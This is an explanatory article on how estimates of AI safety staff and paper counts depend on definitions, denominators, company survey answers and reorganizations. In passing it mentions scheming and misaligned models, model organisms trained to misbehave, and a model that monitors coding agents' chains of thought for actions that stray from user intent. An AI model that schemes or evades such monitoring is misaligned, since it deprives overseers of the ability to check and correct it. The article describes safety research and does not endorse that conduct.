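# Counting AI Safety Staff and Papers: How Classification Shapes Estimates of the Field's Size

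## What a count of AI safety people or papers measures

AI safety is the field of research and practice that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. People work on it in AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofit organisations, and no register lists them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, points out that the field also has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading paper repositories. Anyone measuring the field's size therefore has to decide what belongs to it before counting. The resulting safety tally is the number of people or papers classed as AI safety, given as a total or as a share of a larger group.

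Published tallies differ by a factor of ten or more. An outside tally from September 2025 counted the equivalent of 15 full-time technical safety staff at OpenAI. During the 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter said about 200 people at the company work on safety, according to the live-blog item *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). For papers, ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 in *Still a drop in the bucket*, while Silva and Oduro (2026) found 2,182 at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025 in *Whose Safety?*.

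These counts differ mostly because they cover different things. The estimate of 15 covers teams that work full time on technical safety or on understanding models' internals. Kolter's figure of 200 includes the team that builds guardrails and evaluations, the team that writes the specification of how OpenAI's models should behave, and teams that carry out investigations, as well as the preparedness and alignment teams. Growth explains little of the difference, since OpenAI is unlikely to have multiplied its safety staff by thirteen within a year, and the smaller count of papers covers the later period, when the field was larger.

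### The choices behind a tally

People can be counted by head or in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time workers make one FTE. An engineer who spends Mondays on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and the rest of the week on product features counts as one head but 0.2 FTE of safety work. Papers are easier to count than people but harder to attribute. ETO lists an article under every country where at least one author works, so an article by a team from Berkeley and Tsinghua appears under both the United States and China. The number of papers is also a poor proxy for the number of staff, since people who test unreleased models and write internal reports may publish nothing.

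A count also depends on which kinds of work it defines as AI safety. Technical safety research studies methods for making AI systems safe or for testing whether they are. One example is interpretability, in which researchers try to work out from a model's internal computations why it gives the answers it does. Trust and safety is a company's work on abuse, content moderation, policy enforcement and user protection, such as closing the accounts of people who use a chatbot to write scam emails.

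Post-training is harder to classify as safety work, because the same staff can use the same method to make a model more polite, more useful or less dangerous. It follows pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and it shapes how the model follows instructions, answers and refuses. It includes teaching a model to put its answer in a table when the user asks for one, and teaching it to decline a request for a nerve-agent recipe. Much of post-training is preference tuning, in which people or other models judge which of two or more outputs is better and the training moves the model towards the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by training a second model to predict the judgments and using its predictions as a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the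 judged pairs directly, without this second model.

A narrow definition of safety includes only work aimed at severe misuse, misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) or loss of control. Silva and Oduro use a narrow definition because it matches the risks that trigger action under AI companies' own safety frameworks. They classify a paper on getting a language model to resist malicious prompts as safety, and a paper on helping a narrow vision model cope with altered images as reliability. Even so, most of the papers they counted address catastrophic risks only indirectly. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of their 2,182 papers. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk total 28 papers.

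A broad definition also includes work on robustness, bias, explainability, reliability or everyday harms. ETO counts research that helps AI systems work as intended in real-world use with few harmful side effects, so both the vision paper and a paper on removing racial bias from a credit-scoring model qualify. ETO's staff deliberately made the definition broad. They call any measurement of the field "inherently imprecise" and warn readers with a more specific idea of safety that the figures may cover different research from what they have in mind.

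The narrow count overlaps with the broad one but is not a subset of it. ETO leaves out research agendas, most public-policy research, and work on indirect effects, such as an argument that widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments. Silva and Oduro's safety class includes policy, governance, strategy and forecasting, though few papers fell under those topics.

Two studies that classified the same papers show how much the definition of safety matters. Silva and Oduro matched their data against an earlier study by Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27.3% as safety. They classified 31.0% as reliability, 9.6% as ethics, and 32.1% as general machine learning, the last often because the paper used safety vocabulary in some other technical sense. Silva and Oduro invite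 readers who prefer a broader definition to include the reliability class, which raises the overlap to 58.3%. The difference in scope therefore explains a good part of the gap, but two careful classifiers would still disagree about many of the remaining papers.

A tally can find only what its source includes. ETO searches a very large collection of articles, but only those with English titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro read main-track conference papers and leave out workshops, which excludes a lot of safety work, as does any method that skips preprints and blog posts. Mixing sources is worse than choosing a limited one, because a company puts a paper in an index for different reasons than it puts a post on its front page. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post that compares companies, took Google DeepMind's output from an index of papers and that of OpenAI and Anthropic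 from company blogs, and its author warns readers to discount the resulting difference.

Counts of AI safety staff usually start from a list of teams, and companies reorganize their teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety in July 2026. It was the second such merger in under two years. After a change like that, someone who counts by department could record a fall in safety staff, or a large rise, even if everyone was still doing the same work.

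A count also needs a rule for papers that are only partly about safety. ETO counts an article only if safety is its main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough. Silva and Oduro had a language model score each paper 1 if safety was a side note, 2 if it was a goal of equal weight, and 3 if it was the primary goal. They dropped the papers that scored 1, which cut their safety class by nearly a third, from 3,172 papers to 2,182.

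The last choice is the denominator, the larger group of which safety is given as a share. It can reverse the impression given by the totals. ETO's 45,000 articles are about 2% of all AI research, while a tally of three leading conferences, using a narrow definition, put safety at 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026. Part of the gap comes from the difference in years, but the conference tally also divides by a much smaller and more selective body of work. A growing denominator also makes the share rise more slowly than the count. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase, but the share rose only 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size.

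### One company, several percentages

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 staff. Sixty of them do long-term safety research, 40 test models for dangerous capabilities, 120 do post-training, 150 work in trust and safety, and 30 work on policy. The company's safety share is 3% if only the long-term safety researchers count and 20% if all five groups do.

| Groups counted as safety | People | Share of all 2,000 staff |
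|---|---|---|
| Long-term safety research | 60 | 3% |
| + dangerous-capability testing | 100 | 5% |
| + post-training | 220 | 11% |
| + trust and safety | 370 | 18.5% |
| + policy | 400 | 20% |

The company's staff is the same in every row. Changing the denominator also changes the percentage without any change in staff. If 500 of the 2,000 employees are research staff, the 60 long-term researchers are 12% of research staff but 3% of the company, so a critic who says 3% and a recruiter who says 12% can be talking about the same people. Trust-and-safety and policy staff normally sit outside the research department, so a counter who adds them to the numerator but keeps 500 as the denominator gets 80%, which is not a valid share because the numerator includes people the denominator leaves out.

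The share in the table rises from 5% to 11% when all 120 post-training staff are counted as safety staff. If they spend an average of a quarter of their time on refusals and other harm prevention, that work amounts to 30 FTEs, and the share would be 6.5%. Classifying each person by their main work would exclude them all and leave the share at 5%.

Not everyone adds the groups in the table's order, either. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's tally of job adverts, puts trust and safety and security engineering under "Safety/Security" and puts alignment and interpretability under "Research". At the invented company, a count of "Safety/Security" staff would include the 150 trust-and-safety staff but leave out any of the 60 long-term researchers who work on alignment or interpretability, who are the core of the field under a narrow definition. The scheme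 is a sensible way to sort job adverts, but its count can't be compared with a figure from anyone who sorted them differently.

### Who uses the figures, and what they would like them to be

Funders use counts to judge whether a field is short of people. If the work is important, an estimate of 1,100 FTEs worldwide is a strong argument for more money, and a broader count would weaken that argument. Counts also matter to job seekers. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Whether there are enough jobs for them depends largely on whether the employers are only the organisations in the narrow count or also every company with a post-training team.

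Journalists use headcounts to check what companies say about themselves. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) had left. Departures on that scale can change a narrow count much more than a broad one. If half of the invented company's 60 long-term researchers resigned, the narrowest share would drop from 3% to 1.5% and the broadest from 20% to 18.8%.

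Legislators who want companies to spend a minimum share on safety, or only to report their share, would have to define safety in the law. Otherwise each company can choose its own definition from the table. The definition also affects whom legislators listen to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a discipline's borders help determine which researchers are regarded as experts and join political discussions.

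A company usually gains from a large number, which reassures regulators, customers and recruits. But it might prefer a small one when talking to investors who see safety as a cost, or when arguing that safety is everybody's job and needs no separate department. Advocates can use a small number to show neglect and raise money, or a large one to show that the field is established and offers a career. Whether a number seems large also depends on what a writer compares it with. ETO called 2% of AI research a drop in the bucket. Silva and Oduro, who think a narrow idea of safety has crowded out research on racial and social harm, treat safety's 6.4% share of conference papers in 2025 as evidence of dominance, because research on AI ethics stood at 6.0%.

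### Relabelling and honest disagreement

None of these preferences shows that a particular figure is dishonest. People who have nothing to gain also disagree about the scope of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, and they list RLHF and DPO among the methods for reducing harm from current models. They accept that many safety researchers speak and act as though the field were about catastrophic risks from future systems, but they think those researchers should stop. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, also found that the field addresses a wide range of risks, and contrasts this with the idea that safety is mainly about human extinction. The finding is partly a result of reviewing only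 peer-reviewed papers, since much of the work on advanced AI appears in preprints and on forums, which the review recommends examining next.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to name a separate problem, the deliberate misrepresentation of capability improvements as safety advances. The paper compares safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models and finds that many of the benchmarks correlate strongly with capability and with the computing used in training. A developer could therefore build a more capable model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

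Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test concerns the aim of the work, while Ren and colleagues ask about its effect. Post-training work can pass the first test and fail the second if a team sincerely intends to reduce harm but only makes the model more capable. A team that tunes a model purely to be more engaging fails the test of aim, so even the broad conception doesn't justify counting all 120 of the invented company's post-training staff without asking what they are trying to do.

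To judge whether a company relabelled existing work as safety, readers need to know how it classified that work earlier, because the percentage alone doesn't show this. If the company listed its post-training staff under product quality in January and under alignment in June, and their tasks stayed the same, then the rise from 5% to 11% is a change of label, and the company should say so. If it has always counted them and publishes its definition, a critic who uses a narrower definition can disagree with it but has no grounds to accuse the company of relabelling. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post, urges people to call out the practice and to explain why the work on show fails to address the organisation's actual risks and harms.

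## How companies count their own safety staff

Companies seldom publish how many people they have working on safety, and those that do decide for themselves when to release a number and whom to count. The only ongoing attempt to collect comparable figures is by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology. For its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of outside experts grades leading AI companies. To supplement public documents, the institute sends the companies a survey, which includes a question about safety teams.

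### The institute's question

In the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), quoted here from Anthropic's completed copy, the Future of Life Institute asks about teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". It defines these teams by their topics: scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check), tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, AI control (ways to stop a model doing damage even if it is misaligned), alignment evaluations and risk modelling.

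The company gives each team's name, mission and approximate number of technical FTEs (researchers and research engineers). It should count each person once, under their primary team, and separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research. The institute's examples of product safety are RLHF, jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers (models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content). Its examples of forward-looking research are interpretability and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result).

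The request for FTEs fits poorly with the rule that counts people by their primary team. A researcher who spends 60% of her time on a safety team and 40% on a product is 0.6 of a safety FTE, but the rule counts her as one. A colleague with the opposite split is 0.4 of an FTE but counts as zero. These errors cancel only if the two kinds of people are about equally common, which they won't be in a company where hundreds of product engineers each do a little safety work.

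RLHF is the bigger problem because the institute's list of research topics doesn't cover post-training, yet RLHF comes first among its examples of product safety. A company will leave out its post-training team if it follows the list of topics and include it if it follows the examples. The invented company with 2,000 staff could honestly answer 100 without post-training, 220 with it, or 130 if it counted only the post-training time spent on preventing harm.

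The question does not cover policy staff, investigators or most moderators, because they are neither researchers nor research engineers. The form has no instruction about contractors.

The institute tells companies that they can skip any question that is difficult or inconvenient. It also says that it will publish the responses in full and that they shouldn't include confidential information. A company that treats its staffing as confidential can therefore take part in good faith and still leave the number out.

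### Thirteen responses, three numbers

The institute has published three editions of the index with this question, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Only three of the thirteen company responses in these editions include a number of safety staff, and all three came from two companies.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Areas of work, no number | Seven subteams and projects, no number | Eight subteams and projects, no number |
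| Anthropic | No survey | Names of teams, no number | Names of teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | Survey, but no answer on teams | Survey, but no answer on teams |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | Two teams, no number |
| xAI | 3 FTEs and 1 FTE | Survey, but no answer on teams | No survey |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | Declined | 20 to 30 FTEs | "10+" FTEs |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave the smallest and most exact answer. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it reported three FTEs on a team called "AI Safety Engineer" and one FTE on product safety. The team of three did forward-looking research but also worked on jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. xAI's answer therefore doesn't separate out forward-looking research, as the institute's distinction was meant to do. That research could have taken nearly all of the three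 people's time or only a few hours a week.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, declined to answer in July 2025, citing confidentiality. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it reported 20 to 30 FTEs across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams but chose not to describe their work. In July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), it reported "10+" for a single team, the Safety Center, which works on jailbreak prevention, classifiers and similar product safety.

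Z.ai's two answers cover different teams, so the lower number doesn't show that the company cut its safety staff by half. The evaluation and post-training staff could account for the whole difference, and the Safety Center might even have grown, since "10+" has no upper limit. The right number for July 2026 could be zero under the institute's list of research topics, because the list includes none of the work that Z.ai describes.

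OpenAI first answered with a sentence about teams working on "safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance". In December it named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment, and seven "subteams and projects" under them, including one for automating alignment research and one for faithfulness and anti-scheming. The July 2026 list is the same, with Preparedness added. Because OpenAI mixes teams with projects, even the number of teams is unclear. It also lists dangerous-capability evaluations separately from Preparedness, although they are a large part of what a preparedness team does. Governance and trustworthiness were dropped after the first answer, probably because someone wrote a different kind of answer rather than because the work ended.

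OpenAI could presumably have supplied a figure. Kolter gave a figure of about 200 in court in the same year that the company sent the institute a list without numbers. The institute's survey question would exclude some of those people, but a company that can count the whole group should be able to count part of it.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not respond to the survey in July 2025; the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded responses only from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Anthropic took part in December, citing its "mission and origin as a safety research lab" and naming alignment science, interpretability, the frontier red team and safeguards, "and more". It named the same teams in July 2026. Google DeepMind returned both later surveys, but the published tables show no answer from it about teams. Meta first took part in July 2026 and named an AI security team and a team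 for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment in Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI division.

xAI sent nothing in for the July 2026 edition, and the institute wrote that there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. That is a statement about evidence. A year earlier xAI had reported four FTEs, and nothing in the index shows whether it now had none, the same four or more.

A company loses little by leaving out its safety headcount. The index has one indicator for taking part in the survey and another for technical safety research, but none for headcount. In July 2025 the panel gave its best overall grade to Anthropic, which hadn't returned the survey, and a D to xAI, the only company to give a number. The grades rest on 33 indicators, so xAI's D shouldn't be read as a penalty for disclosing its headcount, but the results also give companies little incentive to disclose theirs.

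The missing data weakens the institute's own advice. In July 2025 it told OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity", and a year later it told xAI to build "a substantial safety team". It gave neither company a starting figure or a target, so neither can show that it has followed the advice.

### Who can get into a company's figure

Outside the survey, companies' statements about their safety staff mostly concern subjects other than AI safety, often social media or responsible business. The largest figure comes from Meta. Mark Zuckerberg told a US Senate hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online in January 2024 that the company had around 40,000 people working on safety and security. That figure includes about 15,000 people who review posts, photos and videos, many of them employed by outside contractors.

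Meta had about 67,000 employees at the time. Dividing 40,000 by 67,000 gives 60%, but that isn't a valid share because the 67,000 leaves out contractors. Most of the work also falls outside even a broad definition of AI safety, because removing a post that a person wrote doesn't make an AI system safer. There is some overlap, since people who police a platform also deal with AI-generated abuse, and Meta uses AI to find harmful posts. The sizes of the two teams Meta named in 2026 would be a better guide to how many of its people work on the risks of its models, but Meta didn't disclose them.

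Microsoft has been more helpful, because it has said how many of its people do the work full time. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time, and that it was a core part of the others' jobs. That makes about 120 full-timers and 230 part-timers. If the part-timers spent a quarter of their time on it on average, the total was about 178 FTEs; if they spent a tenth, it was about 143. Microsoft's 2024 responsible AI transparency report put the headcount at over 400 by the end of 2023, more than half of them full time. The headcount therefore rose by about 14%, much less than the number of full-timers, which rose by around two thirds.

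Responsible AI at Microsoft is closer to the broad definition than the narrow one. It includes fairness, privacy, transparency and the review of sensitive uses, along with red-teaming of the company's AI products. The figure of 400 does not show how many of these people a narrow count would include.

Google DeepMind separates safety work on current products from work on future systems unusually clearly. In August 2024 Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, who work there, described an AGI safety and alignment team that researches the risks of more advanced systems. A separate Gemini safety group did the safety training of the models that Google sells. An outsider who counts only the AGI team gets a narrow figure, while one who adds the Gemini group also counts a good deal of post-training work. The three gave no headcount, but they said the AGI team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37%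 in 2024 up to that point. The team had therefore nearly doubled, which could mean growth from 10 people to 19 or from 50 to 95.

Anthropic's Safeguards team is hard to classify. The company describes it as a group of experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering who find misuse of its Claude models and build defences against it. That is largely trust and safety work, but the team also includes researchers who study how to make models resist jailbreaks. Anthropic's survey answer lists safeguards next to alignment science and interpretability without making clear whether it means only those researchers or the whole team. If the company ever gave a headcount, whether it included the whole team could affect the total more than any other choice.

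Whether security staff count as safety staff depends more on what they protect than on their titles. An engineer who stops thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is preventing severe misuse, which is a narrow safety aim. That engineer may work in the same department as one who protects the payroll system, which doesn't serve that aim. Meta named its AI security team in answer to the Future of Life Institute's question, although security isn't among the listed research topics. The institute says Alibaba Cloud, which didn't return the survey, has a two-layered safety strategy involving both the team behind its Qwen models and Alibaba's general security team. A count of Alibaba's safety staff could vary greatly depending on whether it includes the general security team.

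Policy staff may work for a different company from the one being counted. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Google DeepMind to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team. A count of Google DeepMind's staff would leave out that policy team, but widening the count to all of Google would also add many people who work on search, advertising and copyright.

### What a reorganization does to the count

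OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, which aimed to find out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company said it was integrating the work more closely with the rest of its research.

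Counting by team name would have shown the loss of the whole team, while tracking individuals would have shown only the loss of those who left or changed subject. Few outsiders could track individuals. The former researcher whom Goldman quoted was instead describing departures from all of OpenAI's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence over a longer period.

These readings can differ widely. Suppose the invented company dissolves a team of 20 of its 60 long-term safety researchers. Five resign, nine continue the same projects in other groups, and six start working on products.

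| How the counter decides | Long-term safety researchers left |
|---|---|
| By membership of a safety team | 40 |
| By what each person works on | 49 |
| By who is still employed | 55 |

A critic would quote 40, while the company would quote 55 or say that safety now has the attention of all 500 research staff. The figure of 49 is the best measure of how much safety work goes on, but it is the only one of the three that nobody can get from an organisation chart or LinkedIn. A headcount also doesn't measure output, and the nine people who keep their projects but lose their manager, computing budget and contact with each other may get less done than before.

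OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. It had created the team in September 2024, under Josh Achiam, to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI moved the team's handful of members to other roles, and Achiam became the company's chief futurist. A count of teams with "alignment" in their names would have fallen by one, but a count of technical safety research would hardly have changed, since explaining a mission isn't research into how to make models safe. People who worry about OpenAI's sense of purpose may still have good reasons to object to the closure.

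Other companies have done much the same. In March 2023 Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest of its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Less than two months later, Crampton gave her figure of nearly 350 people. Both reports can be true, because losing seven people would barely change that total, and Microsoft said it was still investing in the team's task of helping product designers foresee harms, through its Office of Responsible AI and elsewhere. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the division that builds generative AI products. A count by team leaves these people out, although some of them kept working to prevent harm from the models behind those products.

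People can also drop out of a company's count by moving to a legally separate organization. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, had become head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company. The foundation plans to fund independent testing, industry standards and safety research. His move reduces a tally of company staff by one, even though he may well do more for safety at the foundation than he did before.

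The survey answers also go out of date quickly. Companies submitted theirs for the July 2026 edition before the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. OpenAI's answer, which describes safety systems and alignment as having separate leaders, therefore predates the July merger that Stan reported.

### Safety as part of everyone's job

When companies break up a safety team, they usually argue that safety works better when it is spread through the organisation. The argument has some merit, because the people who choose the training data, write the reward for RLHF or decide which tools an agent may use affect a model's behaviour more directly than a separate research group does. Such a group can write excellent papers that the product teams never read. Similarly, an aircraft maker's safety depends mostly on ordinary engineers doing their jobs carefully, so the size of its safety department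 is not enough to judge it by.

The survey question is unfair to a company that spreads safety work across its product teams. Because it counts people by their primary team, it leaves out 300 product engineers who each spend a day a week on preventing harm, although their time adds up to 60 FTEs. A rival with 60 full-time staff on a safety team could count all of them for the same number of hours.

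A headcount also misses automated work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models monitors the company's internal coding agents. The model reads the agents' full conversations, including their chains of thought, and raises an alert when an agent's actions may not match what the user intended. Reading all of that would take a large human staff, but for this system a headcount includes only the engineers who built and maintain it.

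Outsiders can't test a company's claim that everyone there works on safety. If the company instead says it has 60 safety researchers, journalists can look for them, former employees can dispute the number, and readers can compare it with next year's figure. But a company could say that everyone works on safety whether its engineers spent a day a week on it or none, and even after losing all its safety specialists. The claim therefore isn't evidence of how much safety work the company does, even if it is true.

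Staff counts also don't show who has the authority to stop a release. An engineer whose bonus depends on shipping a product is badly placed to hold it back, and a dedicated safety team exists partly so that its members can object without working against their own targets. A team of 20 that can block a release may matter more than a team of 200 that can't. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

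A company that believes in the spread-out model could fairly easily make it checkable. Microsoft's figure already covers people who work on safety full-time and part-time, so the company would only need to add the average share of working time that the part-timers spend on safety. A company could also publish a list of the projects it counts as safety work, with the FTEs on each, and keep the list the same after a reorganization. That would take some effort, and managers' estimates of how their staff divide their time are not very accurate. But companies already make such estimates to claim research tax credits, so they could probably make them for safety work too.

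### What the law requires

The EU requires large online companies to count their staff in a neighbouring field, content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year on the people they assign to this work. They have to break the figure down by official EU language and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. Reuters compared the first reports, published in 2023, and found 2,294 moderators at X, 6,125 at TikTok and 16,974 at YouTube.

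The breakdown by language was more useful than the totals. X listed 81 moderators for German and 52 for French, so regulators could see where its moderation was likely to be thin. A moderator who works in three languages can appear in three rows, so adding up the rows gives too many people. But the Act defines content moderation, so a platform can't enlarge its figure by including staff who do other work, such as public relations.

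The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise that their management will oversee the allocation of suitable resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people responsible for managing systemic risks. The code sets no minimum and doesn't ask companies to publish a headcount. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. xAI has therefore promised to staff its risk management properly, but the institute can find no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The EU's AI Office may be able to resolve the matter, because it can ask companies for information that the public doesn't get.

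US securities law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to state how many people it employs and to describe its workforce as far as this is material to the business, but it doesn't require a separate figure for safety staff. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, presents safety on its opening pages as a matter of corporate structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members are to have expertise in AI safety and other fields generally has the power to elect most of the board. The trustees don't test models, so they don't belong in a count of safety staff, but this structure bears on whether anyone at the company listens to the staff who do that work.

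*Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for the news site The Information, gives an outside figure of around 3,000 employees at the company in May 2026. With that total as the denominator, adding or dropping 30 people changes the safety share by one percentage point, so a decision about a single team such as Safeguards could easily change the result.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the internal governance for ensuring the company follows it, but not how many people do the work. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false headcount might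 count as such a statement. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that "about 200 people work on safety" is false, because the company could define safety work in a way that fits the number. "Forty researchers work full time on loss of control" would be much easier to test, which may be one reason companies prefer to name their teams and leave out the numbers.

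## Outside estimates of how many people work on AI safety

Outsiders have to estimate the size of the whole field from team pages, research papers, LinkedIn profiles and guesswork. Much of what they quote comes from Stephen McAleese, who publishes on the online forums where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He put the field at about 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 FTEs in September 2025.

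### McAleese's list of organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the newer figure. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then estimated each organisation's FTEs from its website, team page, LinkedIn and the names on its output. He describes the final number as an intuitive guess. One table lists technical organisations and another lists those working on policy, governance and advocacy.

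The technical table has 70 rows and 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations that still existed in 2025. The non-technical table has 45 rows and 489 FTEs. Adding the 620 and the 489 gives 1,109, which the post rounds to 1,100. A revised version of the post has 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, so the rounded total is still 1,100.

In 2022 he defined AI safety fairly narrowly, as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and he left out bias and the safety of self-driving cars. The 2025 tables fit that definition loosely. The non-technical table lists 15 FTEs each for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study the effects of AI on people today.

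For the big AI companies, McAleese looked at research agendas and publications and estimated how many people worked on them. He included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability.

| Organisation | Technical safety FTEs in McAleese's table |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 5 |

The four companies have 90 FTEs between them, about one-seventh of the technical total. One British government institute has more than any one of them. The technical table has no row for xAI or any Chinese AI company. The non-technical table adds ten FTEs each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for Anthropic, although Anthropic has policy staff.

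One reader was surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he might be underestimating both companies because they had been growing so fast. He also acknowledged that his approach leaves out the hours of people who work on safety only some of the time. Relying on publications probably adds to the undercount.

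Outside the companies, the technical table includes 20 FTEs for MATS, a fellowship that trains new researchers, 18 for Constellation and 10 for LISA, the London Initiative for AI Safety. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes Constellation and LISA as coworking and event spaces in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Some of the 48 FTEs across the three organisations may be resident researchers, but others are presumably people who run programmes and buildings. The table could also count residents a second time under their own organisations.

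Apart Research, which runs research sprints and hackathons, appears twice in the original table, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader asked whether the smaller number was the core team and the larger one included volunteers. McAleese said the duplicate was a mistake and promised to delete it. The revised technical total is only 16 lower, which suggests that he kept the row with 40. If Apart's real staff is closer to 10, the revised list still overcounts it by about 30 people.

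### What his readers objected to

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organisations rather than measured the size of the field. A search for safety organisations won't find a university group that works only on safety but doesn't have the word in its name. The researcher accepted that there was some overcounting too, because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but expected the undercounting to be larger.

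McAleese agreed. He gave the example of someone who identifies as a language-model researcher and splits her time between running ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods. His method counts her as zero. He said he might add an "other" category to account for such people. The CHAI researcher replied that this addressed only half the problem, since some academics work solely on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

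China is the clearest gap. The technical table has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The same researcher pointed to a missing Beijing institute that has AI safety in its name. Its omission probably comes from searching mostly in English, since branding can't explain it. The researcher also mentioned American "responsible AI" centres, such as one at Carnegie Mellon University, most of which belong on the list only under a broad definition. Another reader knew of dozens of missing organisations that do at least some safety work.

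Some objections to individual rows were that the number was too low, and others that it was too high. CHAI is listed at 10, but its researcher would have said about 18. The non-technical table lists 25 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge. A member of its staff wrote that the centre covers a wide range of ethics and humanities research and that perhaps a quarter of it concerns the risks of very advanced AI, which would make the number about 6. McAleese said he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organisation and might have guessed too high.

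Together, these corrections lower the total by only 11. They add 8 people at CHAI and 10 at Google DeepMind, and remove 19 at the Leverhulme Centre and 10 for Apart's duplicate. Readers found these errors only because they happened to know the organisations, so there must be others, but most would have to be in the same direction to change the estimate of 1,100 much. Missing organisations are a bigger concern because leaving them out can only make the estimate too low.

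McAleese has corrected his work in response to such comments before. In 2022 he at first listed ten researchers at an initiative that turned out to have no full-time researchers, and he raised his counts for DeepMind and OpenAI from 5 to 10 each. Readers also noticed that he was counting some people twice, because about half of the leading authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, worked at organisations already on the list. He then checked six months of the forum's authors by hand and found about 80 people who belonged to no listed organisation.

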